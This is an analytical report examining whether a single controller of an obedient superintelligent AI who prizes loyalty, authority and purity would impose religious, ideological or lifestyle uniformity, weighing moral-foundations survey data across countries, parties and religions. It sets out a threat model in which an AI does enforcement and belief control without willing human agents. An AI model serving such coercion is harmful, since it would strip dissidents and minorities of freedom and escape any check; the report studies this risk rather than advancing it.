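# Loyalty, Authority and Purity Values and the Risk That a Single Controller Imposes One Way of Life

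## The worry and the claims it depends on

Moral foundations theory is a social psychology account of why people in every culture make moral judgements and why those judgements differ so much. The American psychologist Jonathan Haidt and several colleagues developed it from 2004 onward. They propose five basic kinds of moral concern, or foundations: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. In their view, people everywhere can draw on all five, but the weight they give to the last three varies a great deal between countries and between political camps within a country.

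While power stays divided, someone who puts great weight on purity or obedience can do only so much to strangers. A superintelligent AI, which far outperforms people at nearly every kind of thinking, could remove that limit. Suppose such a system obeys a controller, either one person or a small group, whom nobody else can check and who cares most about loyalty, authority and purity. The worry is that people who live differently, such as converts, dissidents, gay couples and villages with their own gods, would face imposed uniformity. This is coercion that makes people share a religion, an ideology or a way of living they would not have chosen.

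The psychologists behind the theory were mostly trying to explain moral and political differences, not to predict who would impose their values on others. In *Political Psychology*, an annotated list of publications, Haidt recalls that he started with moral differences across cultures and then, after the 2004 election, explained to a meeting of Democrats why most Americans had preferred George W. Bush to John Kerry. A study can show who thinks flag burning is wrong without showing who would jail people for it, let alone who would do so in every country. Going from disapproval to worldwide enforcement takes several steps, and any of them can fail.

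### From three ethics to five foundations

For much of the later twentieth century, psychologists who studied morality focused on justice. Lawrence Kohlberg described moral development as a child's growing grasp of fairness, and Carol Gilligan added care. Elliot Turiel defined the moral domain as justice, rights and welfare, and so treated rules about food, sex and respect for elders as mere convention. The anthropologist Richard Shweder objected that this was only one morality among several. He and his colleagues analysed how people in India and the United States talked about right and wrong, and identified three "ethics", each with its own view of what the world contains.

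Haidt and Graham (2007) describe three ethics in *When Morality Opposes Justice*. In the ethic of autonomy, the moral world consists of individuals, and rules protect their choices and keep them from harm. In the ethic of community, it consists of families, tribes, guilds and other institutions in which people hold roles, and rules protect the integrity of each role. In the ethic of divinity, it consists of souls housed in bodies. Rules about sex and food protect the soul from degradation, so people are not free to use their bodies as they please.

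Haidt's doctoral research tested Shweder's objection. In *What Makes People Vote Republican?*, Haidt (2008) describes reading short stories to 180 young adults and 180 eleven-year-olds in the United States and Brazil, half of them from higher social classes and half from lower. In one story, a woman privately cuts up an old American flag and cleans her toilet with the pieces. In another, a family cooks and eats its dog after a car has killed it. Most listeners called the acts wrong, even though the stories have no victim. Only students at the University of Pennsylvania consistently said that a harmless act was not wrong. In *Major Articles*, another annotated list, Haidt notes that the gap between social classes within each country was larger than the gap between the two countries, which is a first reason to be wary of inferring a controller's values from nationality.

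Haidt and Joseph (2004), in *Intuitive ethics*, then looked for the psychology behind such patterns. They used five works, two on what all cultures share, two on how cultures differ and one on the social life of chimpanzees. They listed the situations in which each work described people or apes reacting with clear approval or disapproval, and counted how many of the works included each situation. Suffering, reciprocity and hierarchy appeared in all five. Haidt and Joseph added purity because so many religious codes regulate menstruation, diet, sex and the handling of corpses. In a footnote, they mentioned group loyalty as the best candidate for a fifth item on the list.

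Haidt and Joseph describe each of these as a mental module, a fast and partly innate response to a pattern in the social world. A module has a proper domain, the situations it evolved to handle, and an actual domain, everything that now triggers it. For purity, the proper domain is rotting corpses, excrement and other sources of disease. The actual domain is much wider, and their examples of it are taboo ideas such as communism and racism. People can apparently come to feel something like disgust at a doctrine, and this is one way that purity can lead to the policing of opinion. They also point out that adults can teach racism by evoking disgust at the supposed dirtiness of a group. But they add that Hitler also stirred up anger at supposed cheating, which belongs to reciprocity, so persecutors can evidently draw on fairness as well as purity.

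The intuitions themselves are only flashes of feeling. A culture has to develop them into virtues and rules, which differ greatly from one culture to another.

By 2007 loyalty had gone from a footnote to one of five foundations. Haidt and Graham mapped these onto Shweder's scheme: care and fairness underlie the ethic of autonomy, loyalty and authority the ethic of community, and purity the ethic of divinity. The theory became famous for their argument that political liberals build their morality mostly on care and fairness, while conservatives build theirs on all five foundations. A remark near the end of their paper is more relevant to the controller. They write that the statistically normal human society rests on all five foundations, and that modern liberalism is the case that needs a special explanation. If they are right, caring about loyalty, authority and purity is normal for humans,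 so it cannot by itself be what separates a tyrant from a tolerant neighbour.

### Binding values, and what it means to put them first

The names for the two groups of foundations came a little after the foundations. Haidt (2007), in *Moral Psychology and the Misunderstanding of Religion*, contrasted "contractual" societies, which start from the individual, with "beehive" societies, which start from the group. The blogger KP (2008), in *Are conservatives more morally balanced?*, quoted a passage in which Haidt calls care and fairness the "two individualizing foundations" and links the others to the French sociologist Émile Durkheim. By September 2008 Haidt was saying that loyalty, authority and purity support moralities that "bind people into intensely interdependent groups".

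Atari, Haidt and colleagues, in *Morality Beyond the WEIRD* (2023), give the definitions now in use. The individualizing foundations concern protecting individuals from harm and unfair treatment, while the binding foundations concern keeping groups together, maintaining the boundaries of self and group, and tying individuals into larger institutions. They also split fairness into equality and proportionality (the idea that rewards should match contributions), so recent studies often report six foundations instead of five. Their example of a purity violation, in the last row below, comes from Shweder's fieldwork.

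| Foundation | Group | Shweder's ethic | An example of a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care | Individualizing | Autonomy | Clubbing a baby seal to death |
| Fairness | Individualizing | Autonomy | Cheating a partner in a joint venture |
| Loyalty | Binding | Community | Denouncing one's own country while it is at war |
| Authority | Binding | Community | Treating a superior with open contempt |
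| Purity | Binding | Divinity | Among Brahmins in India, a son eating meat in the ten days after his father's death |

A person can hold all of these values at once, so endorsing a value strongly is different from giving it priority when it conflicts with another. A village elder may say that respect for authority and kindness to children are both extremely important, but only a conflict between them, such as a respected official beating a child, would show which the elder puts first. Questionnaires in this field mostly measure endorsement.

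Haidt and Graham asked 1,613 people online how relevant 15 concerns were to their moral judgements. Extreme liberals rated care and fairness far above loyalty, authority and purity, while extreme conservatives rated all five foundations about equally. Graham, Haidt and Nosek reported a similar balance among conservatives across four studies in *Liberals and conservatives rely on different sets of moral foundations* (2009). On these measures, even strong conservatives as a group put loyalty, authority and purity level with care and fairness, not above them. Haidt and Graham say in a footnote that fairness may still be the most important concept in conservatives' everyday judgements. The worry is therefore about a less common sort of person, for whom loyalty, authority or purity outweighs care and fairness.

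### What would count as imposed uniformity

Religious uniformity means one creed or one form of worship. Ideological uniformity means one political doctrine and no open dissent from it. Lifestyle uniformity concerns how people behave, whatever they privately believe, including whom they marry or sleep with, what they eat and wear, and how they raise their children. A regime can pursue one of these without the others. For example, it might tolerate all churches but jail its critics, or allow argument about anything but still punish homosexuality.

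The binding foundations probably encourage uniformity in different areas of life. Haidt and Graham write that in moralities that stress the ingroup, criticizing one's own side during an armed conflict is betrayal or even treason. That view provides a motive for controlling speech. Purity has more to do with bodies and worship. Authority can support any of the three kinds of uniformity, depending on what the authority commands.

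Imposition also comes in degrees:

1. **Official favour.** The state honours one faith, doctrine or form of family through public money, holidays or school ceremonies. Everyone else carries on as before.
2. **Civil disadvantage.** People who do not conform break no law, but they lose access to jobs, schools or public office.
3. **Legal penalties.** Courts fine, imprison or execute people for their worship, speech or conduct.
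4. **Control of belief.** The state works on what people think, through schooling, surveillance and control of information, until they no longer want to live in any other way.

Official favour falls short of imposed uniformity because it coerces nobody, and several liberal democracies have an established church. Civil disadvantage is a borderline case, and whether it counts as imposed uniformity depends on how much people stand to lose. The worry is mainly about legal penalties and control of belief.

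Rulers have found it hard to control what people believe. Haidt and Graham doubt that anyone could teach children to love their enemies as easily as to hate them, and suggest that Mao's China instilled such "unnatural" beliefs only imperfectly and with great effort. But Haidt and Joseph think moral education works best when parents, teachers and television all send the same message, and they expect it to succeed for conservative parents who homeschool their children and restrict what they watch. A controller in charge of every classroom and screen could try the same method on a whole population, and an AI could do much of the work.

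### The five claims

To get from a controller with binding values to legal penalties or control of belief for everyone else, the following would have to be true:

1. Many people put binding values first.
2. Those people want strict rules enforced.
3. They want the rules to bind everyone, and not only their own group.
4. The person who becomes controller is likely to be one of them.
5. Secure power and an obedient AI would not soften the wish.

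The first claim concerns how common such people are. The worry could survive without it, since one such person is enough if that person is the controller. But if such people are rare, the fourth claim depends on some process that selects them. Studies that force a choice would support the first claim if, for example, large shares of people in representative samples stood by their group even when this harmed an innocent stranger. High scores for loyalty and purity alongside equally high scores for care would count against it, and the early American results look like this. Comparisons between countries need particular caution because Atari and colleagues report that the original questionnaire lacked measurement invariance, meaning that it did not work the same way in different populations.

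People can disapprove of something without wanting the law to forbid it. A devout person may think drinking a sin and still oppose prohibition. Haidt summarizes three studies in which college students, asked whom they wanted to deal with, were put off more by moral differences than by demographic ones, but wanting to avoid people is much milder than wanting to force them to change. The second claim would gain support if people who put binding values first backed fines or prison for harmless violations, even after researchers controlled for religiosity and for an authoritarian predisposition, which is a lasting preference for sameness and obedience over difference and freedom. It would lose support if the link disappeared with those controls. A fair test also needs a comparison group, because people who care most about equality want laws too, and a controller with strong views about fairness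 might be just as ready to enforce them.

Whether a rule reaches outsiders depends on its scope, meaning the people its holder intends it to bind. A Brahmin who condemns the son for eating meat may believe that every bereaved son owes his father the same abstinence, or only that Brahmin sons do. The condemnation alone does not show which. Support for penalties on foreigners and members of other faiths would be evidence for the third claim. It would be evidence against the claim if people were strict with their own group but indifferent to what outsiders do. There is some reason to expect this pattern, because loyalty is by nature loyalty to a particular group.

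The ethic of community assigns different duties to people in different social positions, so a controller who took it as a model might not make everyone alike. Men and women, elders and juniors, and masters and servants would each have their own rules. This could be as coercive as a single code, and it would still be imposed uniformity, since everyone would have to live within one social order. A test that checked only whether people behave alike would miss this kind of uniformity.

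The fourth claim moves from populations to one individual. Haidt observes that moral differences within any nation are usually larger than differences between nations, so national averages are a weak guide to the values of the person at the top. The moral profiles of people who reach such positions in governments, armies, religious movements and AI companies would be better evidence. The claim is stronger if those routes to power favour people who prize obedience and group loyalty, and weaker if they favour people who, like the Pennsylvania students, are highly educated and slow to condemn a harmless act.

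Evidence on the last claim has to come from rulers whose position became safe. Some may have relaxed once they had no rivals left, and others may have gone further because nobody could stop them. The effect of safety may also differ between moral foundations. According to Haidt and Graham, people despise those who betray the group particularly in times of conflict, so a controller without enemies might demand less loyalty. Disgust at other people's food or sexual behavior does not obviously depend on having an enemy. An obedient AI would let a controller enforce rules without willing police or clerks, which no earlier ruler could do.

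### The case for a binding society

Haidt and Graham (2009), in *Planet of the Durkheimians*, defend binding values, which have so far appeared mostly as a hazard. Durkheim held that people need shared norms and fall into anomie, or normlessness, without them. Haidt and Graham combine this idea with moral foundations theory to argue against the view that people who defend an existing social order must have some non-moral reason for it, such as fear of change. They suggest that the motive may be better described as a moral desire to protect society, its groups, and the structures and constraints that are "often (though not always) beneficial for individuals".

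Haidt's 2008 essay describes the benefits more fully. It contrasts Durkheim with John Stuart Mill, who held that preventing harm to others was the only good reason to coerce anyone. Haidt grants that a society based on Mill's view can be peaceful, open and creative, but thinks it can also decay into "a nation of shoppers". He describes a Durkheimian society at its best as a stable network of nested and overlapping groups that care for their members and restrain them from a life of shallow and selfish pleasures. Members also get the thrill of losing themselves in something larger, as singers do in a choir.

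Haidt came to this view partly through fieldwork. In 1993, as a 29-year-old liberal atheist, he went to Bhubaneswar, an Indian temple town, where he dined with men whose wives served the meal in silence and went back to the kitchen. His shock wore off within weeks, and he began to see a world in which the extended family, including its servants, was the basic unit of society, and honouring elders, gods and guests mattered more than equality.

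Beyond personal impressions, Haidt's 2007 essay cites American surveys that link religious belief to greater happiness, better health, a longer life and more giving to charity. Graham and Haidt (2010) argue that the deeper purpose of religion is to strengthen a community, and that a researcher who studies only beliefs is like a spectator who watches only the ball and misses the point of the game. If they are right, a controller who wanted the benefits of a binding society would need people to take part in shared practices, but would have much less reason to control their private beliefs.

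The Durkheimian argument also contains a reason to leave other people's customs alone. Haidt and Graham quote the American writer Irving Kristol, who thought that long-lived institutions embody a collective wisdom nobody can fully explain. They conclude that such institutions deserve the benefit of the doubt. A controller who took this seriously would hesitate to replace every other society's institutions with those of a single society. This is an argument against the third claim, but it only works on a controller who gives foreign traditions the respect that conservatives usually reserve for their own.

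The benefits also go mainly to people who fit in. Haidt's own sketch of a Durkheimian society includes "punishing the deviants" and severe limits on autonomy from birth. A visitor's sympathy for his hosts in Bhubaneswar is a poor guide to how much the arrangement harms a wife or a servant who would prefer a different one. The survey results come from a country where believers can change churches or give up religion, so the happiness of those believers is weak evidence about people who are not free to leave their community. Haidt concedes in the same essay that contractual societies offer the best hope of living together peacefully in diverse modern nations. A world under one controller would be more diverse than any of those nations, and nobody could emigrate from it.

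## Measuring who puts loyalty, authority and purity first

Most of what psychologists know about how binding values vary around the world comes from two questionnaires. Both measure how strongly people endorse these values, not whether they put them first, but the results show where the values are strong and whether people who hold them strongly care less about individuals.

### The two questionnaires

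Graham and colleagues published the first Moral Foundations Questionnaire (MFQ-1) in 2011. It has 30 items in two parts. In one part, respondents rate how relevant certain considerations are to deciding whether something is right or wrong, such as whether some people were treated differently from others (a fairness item). In the other, they rate how far they agree with moral statements, such as that people should not do disgusting things even if nobody is harmed (a purity item). Each foundation has six items, and a person's score for that foundation is the average of their answers.

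Atari and colleagues describe problems with this questionnaire outside the English-speaking countries where its developers had mostly tested it. The statement that some acts are wrong because they are unnatural was hard to translate into Persian. One purity item was about whether someone had acted in a way God would approve of, so believers scored high on purity partly because of their religion. In most non-Western populations, answers to the care and fairness items were not consistent enough with one another to give a dependable score.

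To compare countries, researchers need measurement invariance, which comes in degrees. At a minimum, the items must group into the same foundations in every country. A stricter level requires each item to be an equally good indicator of its foundation in every country. The strictest requires people with the same values to give the same answers wherever they live. If Chileans answer one purity item half a point lower than Egyptians who care equally about purity, because the translated sentence sounds old-fashioned, then part of any gap between the two national averages comes from the wording.

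The MFQ-1 has mostly failed these tests. Researchers gave a 20-item short form to students in 27 countries and first tested the five-foundation model in nine of them. The model failed in all nine. It estimated a correlation above 1 between at least one pair of foundations, which is impossible and suggests that the answers did not reflect five separate concerns. Atari and colleagues cite this work as evidence that the short form cannot be used for meaningful comparisons between countries.

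Doğruyol and colleagues reported a more favourable result in *The five-factor model of the moral foundations theory is stable across WEIRD and non-WEIRD cultures* (2019). They found the same five foundations in 30 societies, but the items did not measure them equally well in WEIRD (Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic) and non-WEIRD societies. So even this result gives little reason to trust comparisons of national averages.

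Atari and colleagues designed the second questionnaire, the MFQ-2, to solve these problems. They wrote 116 candidate statements, tested them in India, the United States, Iran, Ecuador and China, and dropped the weaker ones at each stage. The final version has 36 statements, six for each foundation. Respondents rate from 1 to 5 how well each statement describes them.

| Foundation | Something a high scorer would agree with |
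|---|---|
| Care | It hurts to see someone ignore another person's needs |
| Equality | Ideally, everyone would end up with about the same amount of money |
| Proportionality | People who work harder should end up richer |
| Loyalty | It is upsetting when people feel no loyalty to their country |
| Authority | Respect for authority is among the most important things to teach a child |
| Purity | People who stay virgins until marriage deserve admiration |

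The names of the foundations are broader than the statements used to measure them. The purity statements are mostly about sexual restraint. Those about chastity and virginity have loadings of .84 and .79 on the purity factor, where 1 would be a perfect match, while those about natural medicine, foul language and the body as a temple all have loadings below .30. The three best indicators of loyalty are all about one's country. High purity scores are therefore more relevant to lifestyle uniformity than to a single creed, and high loyalty scores mostly reflect patriotism. Only one of the 36 statements mentions punishment; it is about cheaters and counts towards proportionality.

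The MFQ-2 has held up fairly well since then. When 1,099 people in Türkiye answered it, their answers closely fitted the six foundations. But their scores were only weakly related to how generous and cooperative they were in games with a chance of real payment. A controller's answers to such a questionnaire might be an equally poor guide to how they would act.

### Distance from the United States

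Atari and colleagues' project covered 25 populations, but its main results come from 3,902 people in 19 countries, about 205 in each. The team recruited them through online panels in May 2021 and aimed for a balanced mix of ages, genders and political views in each country. But people who answer online surveys in Nigeria or Egypt are probably more urban and better educated than most people there.

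For 14 of the 19 countries, they also had an index of cultural distance from the United States, where 0 means two populations are culturally identical. The table gives the correlation between this distance and each foundation. The last column, a check on measurement invariance, gives the share of item intercepts (the typical answers of people with the same underlying values) that differed between countries. Atari and colleagues treat anything up to 25% as acceptable.

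| Foundation | Correlation with cultural distance | Intercepts that differed |
|---|---|---|
| Purity | .43 | 39.5% |
| Loyalty | .25 | 24.6% |
| Proportionality | .18 | 11.4% |
| Care | .16 | 5.3% |
| Equality | .16 | 21.9% |
| Authority | .15 | 16.7% |

All six correlations are positive, though the one for equality is not statistically significant after a correction for multiple tests. People in countries less like the United States endorse nearly everything a little more strongly, including care. Authority rises with distance no faster than care does, which is surprising if one thinks of deference as the mark of a non-Western morality. Purity is much more closely tied to distance. The square of a correlation is roughly the share of variation that two measures have in common, which is about 18% for purity and 2% for authority.

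Purity is also the least reliable foundation to compare across countries. It fails the invariance check by a wide margin, and loyalty, which has the next strongest link with distance, only just passes. Atari and colleagues trace much of the problem with purity to answers from Argentina and Chile and to the statement about the body as a temple. The average purity score is 4.19 in Egypt and 2.51 in Ireland, a gap probably too wide for wording alone to explain, but smaller differences between countries are much less trustworthy.

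Some evidence does not fit a simple contrast between a West that values care and other societies that value purity. In *The Evolutionary Stability of Moral Foundations*, Avataneo, Norman and Persico (2025) built a game-theoretic model of how moral principles might survive natural selection. It predicted that more market-oriented societies would have more sanctity, another name for purity, and less care. They found support for this in data from the World Values Survey. Their definitions are specific to the model, so the result does not flatly contradict the correlations above, but it is a reason not to assume that purity fades wherever markets develop.

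### Whether binding values crowd out care

The worry about a controller would be more serious if people who prize loyalty, authority and purity tended to be indifferent to individuals. American data don't rule this out. Atari and colleagues analysed MFQ-1 answers from 262,629 American visitors to YourMorals, a research website. Care and fairness formed one cluster, and loyalty, authority and purity formed another, with almost no links between the two. An American's respect for authority is therefore a poor guide to how much that person cares about suffering.

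Most other countries don't show the split found in the United States. Atari and colleagues used the MFQ-2 to draw a similar network for each of their 19 countries, with an algorithm that groups foundations whose scores rise and fall together. In 16 countries it produced a single cluster. They report four exceptions but name only three (Ireland, New Zealand and Peru), which must be the right number because the total is 19. In Ireland and New Zealand, care and equality formed a separate cluster, much as in the United States. In Peru, equality and purity formed one cluster and everything else formed the other. Even in these three countries, the two clusters were moderately related.

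In most of the sample, people who score high on loyalty, authority and purity also tend to score high on care. Authority had the strongest ties to the other foundations in 14 of the 19 countries. Care had stronger ties in countries further from the United States on the distance index, such as Nigeria and Kenya, with a correlation of .76 across the 14 countries on the index.

Part of this pattern may come from respondents who tend to agree with any statement. Agreeing with any of the 36 statements raises a score, so these respondents will score high on every value. Samples of about 205 are also small for estimating networks. But if the pattern is real, people who strongly value obedience and feel nothing for those who must obey are unusual in most of these countries.

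High care scores make cruelty for its own sake less likely, but they do not guarantee that a person will leave others alone. A father can love his daughter and still force her into a marriage that he thinks will keep her respectable. Someone who believes that unbelievers will suffer for eternity has a caring reason to convert them by force.

### Egypt, Ireland and the meaning of an average

Atari and colleagues publish national averages that show which values score highest in each country. Egyptians average 4.42 for loyalty, 4.18 for authority and 4.19 for purity. Together these three "binding" values average 4.26, which is 0.12 below the Egyptian average of 4.38 for care. In Ireland the binding values average 3.10, which is 0.91 below the average of 4.01 for care. Egyptians also score higher than the Irish on care.

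Fairness is also an individualizing foundation, so one might include equality, which changes the result. Care and equality together average 3.97 in Egypt, below Egypt's binding average, and 3.48 in Ireland, still above Ireland's. The table shows the same calculation for some other countries, along with a version with proportionality, the other half of the old fairness foundation.

| Country | Loyalty, authority and purity | Care | Care and equality | Care and proportionality |
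|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egypt | 4.26 | 4.38 | 3.97 | 4.38 |
| Nigeria | 4.04 | 4.32 | 3.61 | 4.23 |
| Peru | 3.51 | 3.62 | 3.13 | 3.69 |
| Russia | 3.60 | 3.96 | 3.60 | 4.12 |
| Japan | 2.65 | 3.03 | 2.65 | 3.09 |
| Ireland | 3.10 | 4.01 | 3.48 | 3.87 |

Care alone scores higher than the binding average in all 19 countries. When care is averaged with equality, the binding average is higher in ten countries (Colombia, Egypt, Kenya, Mexico, Morocco, Nigeria, Peru, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates), lower in seven, and tied in Japan and Russia. When care is averaged with proportionality instead, the binding average is not higher in any country.

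The reversal therefore depends entirely on the equality statements, all six of which concern how people should share money, rewards or resources. A Kenyan who thinks that hard workers deserve more pay will lower the average for care and equality without being any more willing to sacrifice a person for the group. So these figures don't show that ten countries put the group before the individual.

Individual binding values score higher than care in a few countries. Loyalty scores higher in Egypt and the United Arab Emirates, authority in Colombia, and both in Mexico and Peru. The largest gap is 0.19, for authority in Peru, and some are only 0.01. Purity scores lower than care in every country, including the most religious ones.

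Care scores higher than binding values everywhere, but even this is weak evidence that people put care first, because some statements are easier to agree with than others. Almost anyone can say that compassion for people who suffer is a virtue, while admiring people for their virginity is a more specific commitment. Egyptians who score 4.38 on care and 4.26 on binding values therefore do not necessarily put care first. Tests of measurement invariance do not solve this problem, because they compare answers to the same statements in different countries, not answers to different statements in the same country.

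Averages also do not show what share of people score higher on binding values than on care. In Ireland, people's care scores exceed their binding scores by 0.91 on average. If this gap follows a bell curve across individuals with a standard deviation of 0.5, about 3% of Irish people score higher on binding values. With a standard deviation of 1, about 18% do. The same assumptions give about 41% and 45% for Egypt. The published averages are not enough to tell which figure is closer, because the spread depends on how strongly people's care and binding scores are correlated.

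These percentages don't measure how many people would put the group first in a real conflict. Someone who scores 4.3 on care and 4.4 on binding values is close to evenly balanced, and the worry is about people with a large imbalance. Avataneo and colleagues call the extreme case, in which a moral principle outweighs every other consideration, "moral overdrive". In their model, each of the five foundations can survive evolution in this form in at least one kind of interaction, but never in one where it makes people better off overall. The model doesn't estimate how many such people exist, but it suggests that fanatics of care and fairness are as possible in principle as fanatics of purity.

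### Political camps

Kivikangas, Fernández-Castilla, Järvelä and colleagues tested the theory's contrast between left and right in *Moral foundations and political orientation* (2021), a meta-analysis of 89 samples with about 227,000 people. They confirmed that people on the left scored higher on care and fairness, while people on the right scored higher on the binding foundations of loyalty, authority and purity. Social conservatism was more strongly linked to the binding foundations than economic conservatism was, so opposition to social change predicts a person's view of purity better than support for low taxes does.

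Kivikangas and colleagues also found that data from YourMorals, the source of much of the early evidence, exaggerate the divide between left and right. The site's visitors, who go there to explore their own morals, showed a larger divide than other samples did. The divide was also wider in the United States and New Zealand than in the European countries in the analysis. More than half of the samples were American, so it remained unclear whether the pattern was specific to Western countries.

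*Moral foundations, political identity and culture outside the USA* (Castilla-Estévez, 2026) excluded American samples and pooled 46 studies with 96,851 people from 89 countries, Hong Kong and Taiwan. The correlations with being on the right were .39 for authority, .36 for purity, .28 for loyalty, −.15 for care and −.24 for fairness. So the left-right pattern holds outside the United States. People on the right value authority noticeably more than people on the left do, but are only slightly less concerned with care.

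The size of the left-right divide varied widely between samples, partly because of culture. Castilla-Estévez found that authority predicted a person's politics better in more egalitarian cultures, and that purity predicted it less well in societies with more traditional values. Cultural measures made no clear difference for care or loyalty. People on the left and right differed less on all five foundations in samples that leaned right on average.

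One likely explanation is that nearly everyone in a traditional society endorses binding values, including people on the left. A candidate's party would then be a better guide to their morals in Sweden than in Egypt. Excluding the right would not keep strong believers in purity away from a superintelligent AI.

This meta-analysis came out in 2026 but covers studies only up to 2020, so it contains no results from the MFQ-2. Relatively few of its samples came from Asia. Many of the participants outside the West had taken the YourMorals survey in English, and Castilla-Estévez suspects that they are closer to English-speaking culture than their neighbours are.

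Atari and colleagues asked people in 19 countries to place themselves on a ten-point scale from left to right, then used all six foundations at once to predict the answer. Authority and equality were the strongest predictors. Authority predicted a position further to the right, with a coefficient of 0.55, and equality predicted one further to the left, with a coefficient of 0.57. Purity added little beyond the other foundations, with a coefficient of 0.13. None of these studies can show whether people choose the political side that suits their morals or take on the morals of their side.

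### Religious groups

Purity scores differ more by religion than by politics. In the 19-country data, the average purity score was 3.94 among Muslims, 3.21 among Christians and 2.45 among people with no religion. Average care scores followed the same order with much smaller gaps, at 4.18, 4.03 and 3.72. Care exceeded the average of the three binding values by 0.14 among Muslims, 0.36 among Christians and 0.75 among people with no religion.

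These figures cannot separate the influence of Islam from that of region, because about five in six of the Muslim respondents came from Egypt, Morocco, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. The sample also included too few Hindus, Buddhists and Jews to analyse. Atari and colleagues conclude that moral differences between religions are larger than those between nations, but their figures for this appear to come from a model that predicts how religious people are, not from a direct comparison of moral scores.

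How devout people are matters as well as which religion they belong to. *Religious Moral Righteousness Over Care* (Saroglou and Craninx, 2021) combined 45 studies, most of them American, and separated ordinary religiosity from fundamentalism and from spirituality.

| | Care | Fairness | Loyalty | Authority | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Religiosity | .09 | −.02 | .26 | .31 | .51 |
| Fundamentalism | .00 | −.13 | .29 | .38 | .62 |
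| Spirituality | .30 | .19 | .18 | .13 | .37 |

More religious people tend to value purity much more than average, but care only slightly more than average. Fundamentalists show the same pattern more strongly and score a little below average on fairness. People who describe themselves as spiritual tend to score higher on all five foundations, though only three studies measured this. Religiosity was more strongly linked to authority and purity in the United States than in other Western countries. Its correlation with purity was .55 in the United States and .37 in the other countries. Most of these studies used the MFQ-1, which includes an item about God, but Saroglou and Craninx report that a clear link with purity remained in their own data after they removed that item.

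Still, these correlations have the same limitation as the national averages. They show that religious people value purity more than other people do, but not that religious people value purity more than they value care.

The Israeli psychologist Shalom Schwartz developed a rival survey that covers ten basic values, such as tradition, conformity, hedonism and benevolence. Respondents rate each value as a guiding principle in their lives, from "opposed to my values" to "of supreme importance". This comes somewhat closer to measuring priority than asking whether a statement describes someone. Saroglou and Craninx reviewed results from 42 samples with more than 22,000 people. Religious people gave more weight than others to tradition and conformity, and less to hedonism and personal autonomy. These differences were at least twice as large as the one for benevolence, which means concern for people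 one is close to. Religious people and others did not differ on universalism, which extends that concern to everyone.

Atari and colleagues found a similar contrast when they gave the MFQ-2 and parts of Schwartz's survey to the same respondents, most of them American. Benevolence correlated almost as strongly with authority (.48) as with care (.50). Valuing social justice and equality correlated at .51 with care but only about .1 with loyalty, authority and purity. People who hold binding values strongly seem to be kind to those near them without being especially concerned with justice for everyone. For a controller whose decisions would affect billions of strangers, concern for justice could matter more than kindness to those nearby.

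The closest thing to a direct test of priority is a set of experiments by Saroglou and colleagues in Belgium, who wrote nine dilemmas in which keeping to a principle would badly hurt somebody. In one, telling the truth would cause irreparable harm to an old acquaintance who is terminally ill. In another, a citizen must choose between obeying the authorities and hiding a good friend. Religious people were more likely than others to stand by the principle when the harm was mild, but not when it was severe. Authoritarian believers, however, tended to choose the principle over another person's welfare, and reminders of religion made them more likely to do so.

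The American results were less encouraging. Religiosity in general was associated with following the rule and giving less weight to the good that breaking it would do. Saroglou and Craninx attribute this to the belief that God is the only source of morality. Some of the principles in these studies, such as honesty and strict equal treatment, are not binding values, so the experiments measure rigidity about rules as much as devotion to the group. Because the evidence comes from Belgium and the United States, it doesn't show what people in Egypt, Nigeria or Peru would choose.

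## Testing whether these values lead people to want strict rules

In the Belgian dilemmas, people decided how they themselves would act, whereas the second claim is that people who put binding values first want strict rules enforced on everyone else.

Researchers have compared how strict whole societies are, and have asked individuals how strict they would like their country to be and, less often, what should happen to people who break the rules. Binding values are associated with strictness in all three kinds of research. The association is strongest in comparisons of whole societies, but the concern in this report is about a single person.

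### Tight and loose societies

Cultural tightness is how strong a society's norms are and how severely it punishes people who break them. The idea comes from anthropology. P. J. Pelto studied 21 traditional societies and placed the Hutterites, who live in Christian farming communes, among the tightest and the Kung hunter-gatherers of southern Africa among the loosest.

In *Differences Between Tight and Loose Cultures*, Gelfand et al. (2011) applied the idea to modern nations by surveying 6,823 people in 33 nations between 2000 and 2003. About half were students. Respondents rated six statements about their own country, such as that it has many social norms, that others strongly disapprove when someone acts inappropriately, and that people almost always comply with the norms. Tightness scores averaged 6.5 and ranged from 1.6 in Ukraine to 12.3 in Pakistan. The United States scored 5.1, China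 7.9 and India 11.0.

The team then compared these scores with other facts about each country, after adjusting for national income.

| Feature of the country | Correlation with tightness |
|---|---|
| Keeps the death penalty | .60 |
| Attendance at religious services | .54 |
| Autocratic rule that suppresses dissent | .47 |
| Taking part in petitions and demonstrations | −.40 |
| Civil liberties | −.45 |
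| Openness of the media | −.53 |

In countries where people describe strong norms in daily life, the state also tends to punish more harshly and to control what people can say. These tight countries also have fewer murders and burglaries. It is unclear whether strong norms lead to state control or the reverse. An autocrat can make people comply, and they will then truthfully report that everyone complies. Gelfand's team think that institutions and norms probably reinforce each other.

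They argue that some countries became tight because of danger. People who face floods, invasions or epidemics need to coordinate, and strong norms backed by punishment help them do it. Tightness correlates at .47 with natural disasters and at .41 with territorial threats from neighbours between 1918 and 2001.

A tightness score does not show what the rules are about. Norwegians rated their country slightly tighter (9.5) than Turks rated theirs (9.2), yet Norway has no death penalty and protects dissent. A society can be strict about queueing, noise and punctuality but not about religion. Respondents also used the six statements to describe their country, not to say whether they liked it that way, so a dissident in Pakistan could agree with all six. Because the team did not measure moral foundations, their data cannot show whether binding values are related to tightness.

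### What 90 societies find inappropriate

A much larger survey, *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures* (2025), did measure both. It covers 25,422 people in 90 societies, who answered in 2023 and 2024. They rated 150 combinations of 15 behaviours and 10 situations, such as singing in a library, crying on a bus or kissing in a job interview, on a six-step scale from extremely inappropriate to extremely appropriate.

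The same people answered nine dilemmas that made them choose between an individualizing concern and a binding one. In a typical dilemma, someone must either cause another person pain or be disloyal to their own kin, and the respondent says which is right. The dilemmas therefore measure which concern people put first, which the standard moral foundations questionnaires do not. Society scores ranged from −1.9 in Ethiopia, the most group-oriented, to 1.3 in Sweden, the most individual-oriented. The scores are relative to other societies, so a score below zero does not mean that most people in a country would choose loyalty to kin over sparing someone pain.

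The researchers also included a version of the older questionnaire and calculated how much more weight each society gave to individualizing concerns than to binding ones. This difference correlated at .81 with the dilemma scores. Endorsement therefore seems to indicate fairly well which societies put the group first more than others do, but not how many people in each society do so.

Among the 71 societies in the main analysis, the dilemma score accounts for 57% of the variation in overall permissiveness (a correlation of about .75). Societies that put individuals first have looser everyday norms. The result held after adjusting for national income, education, urban background, and similarities between societies that are neighbours or have related languages.

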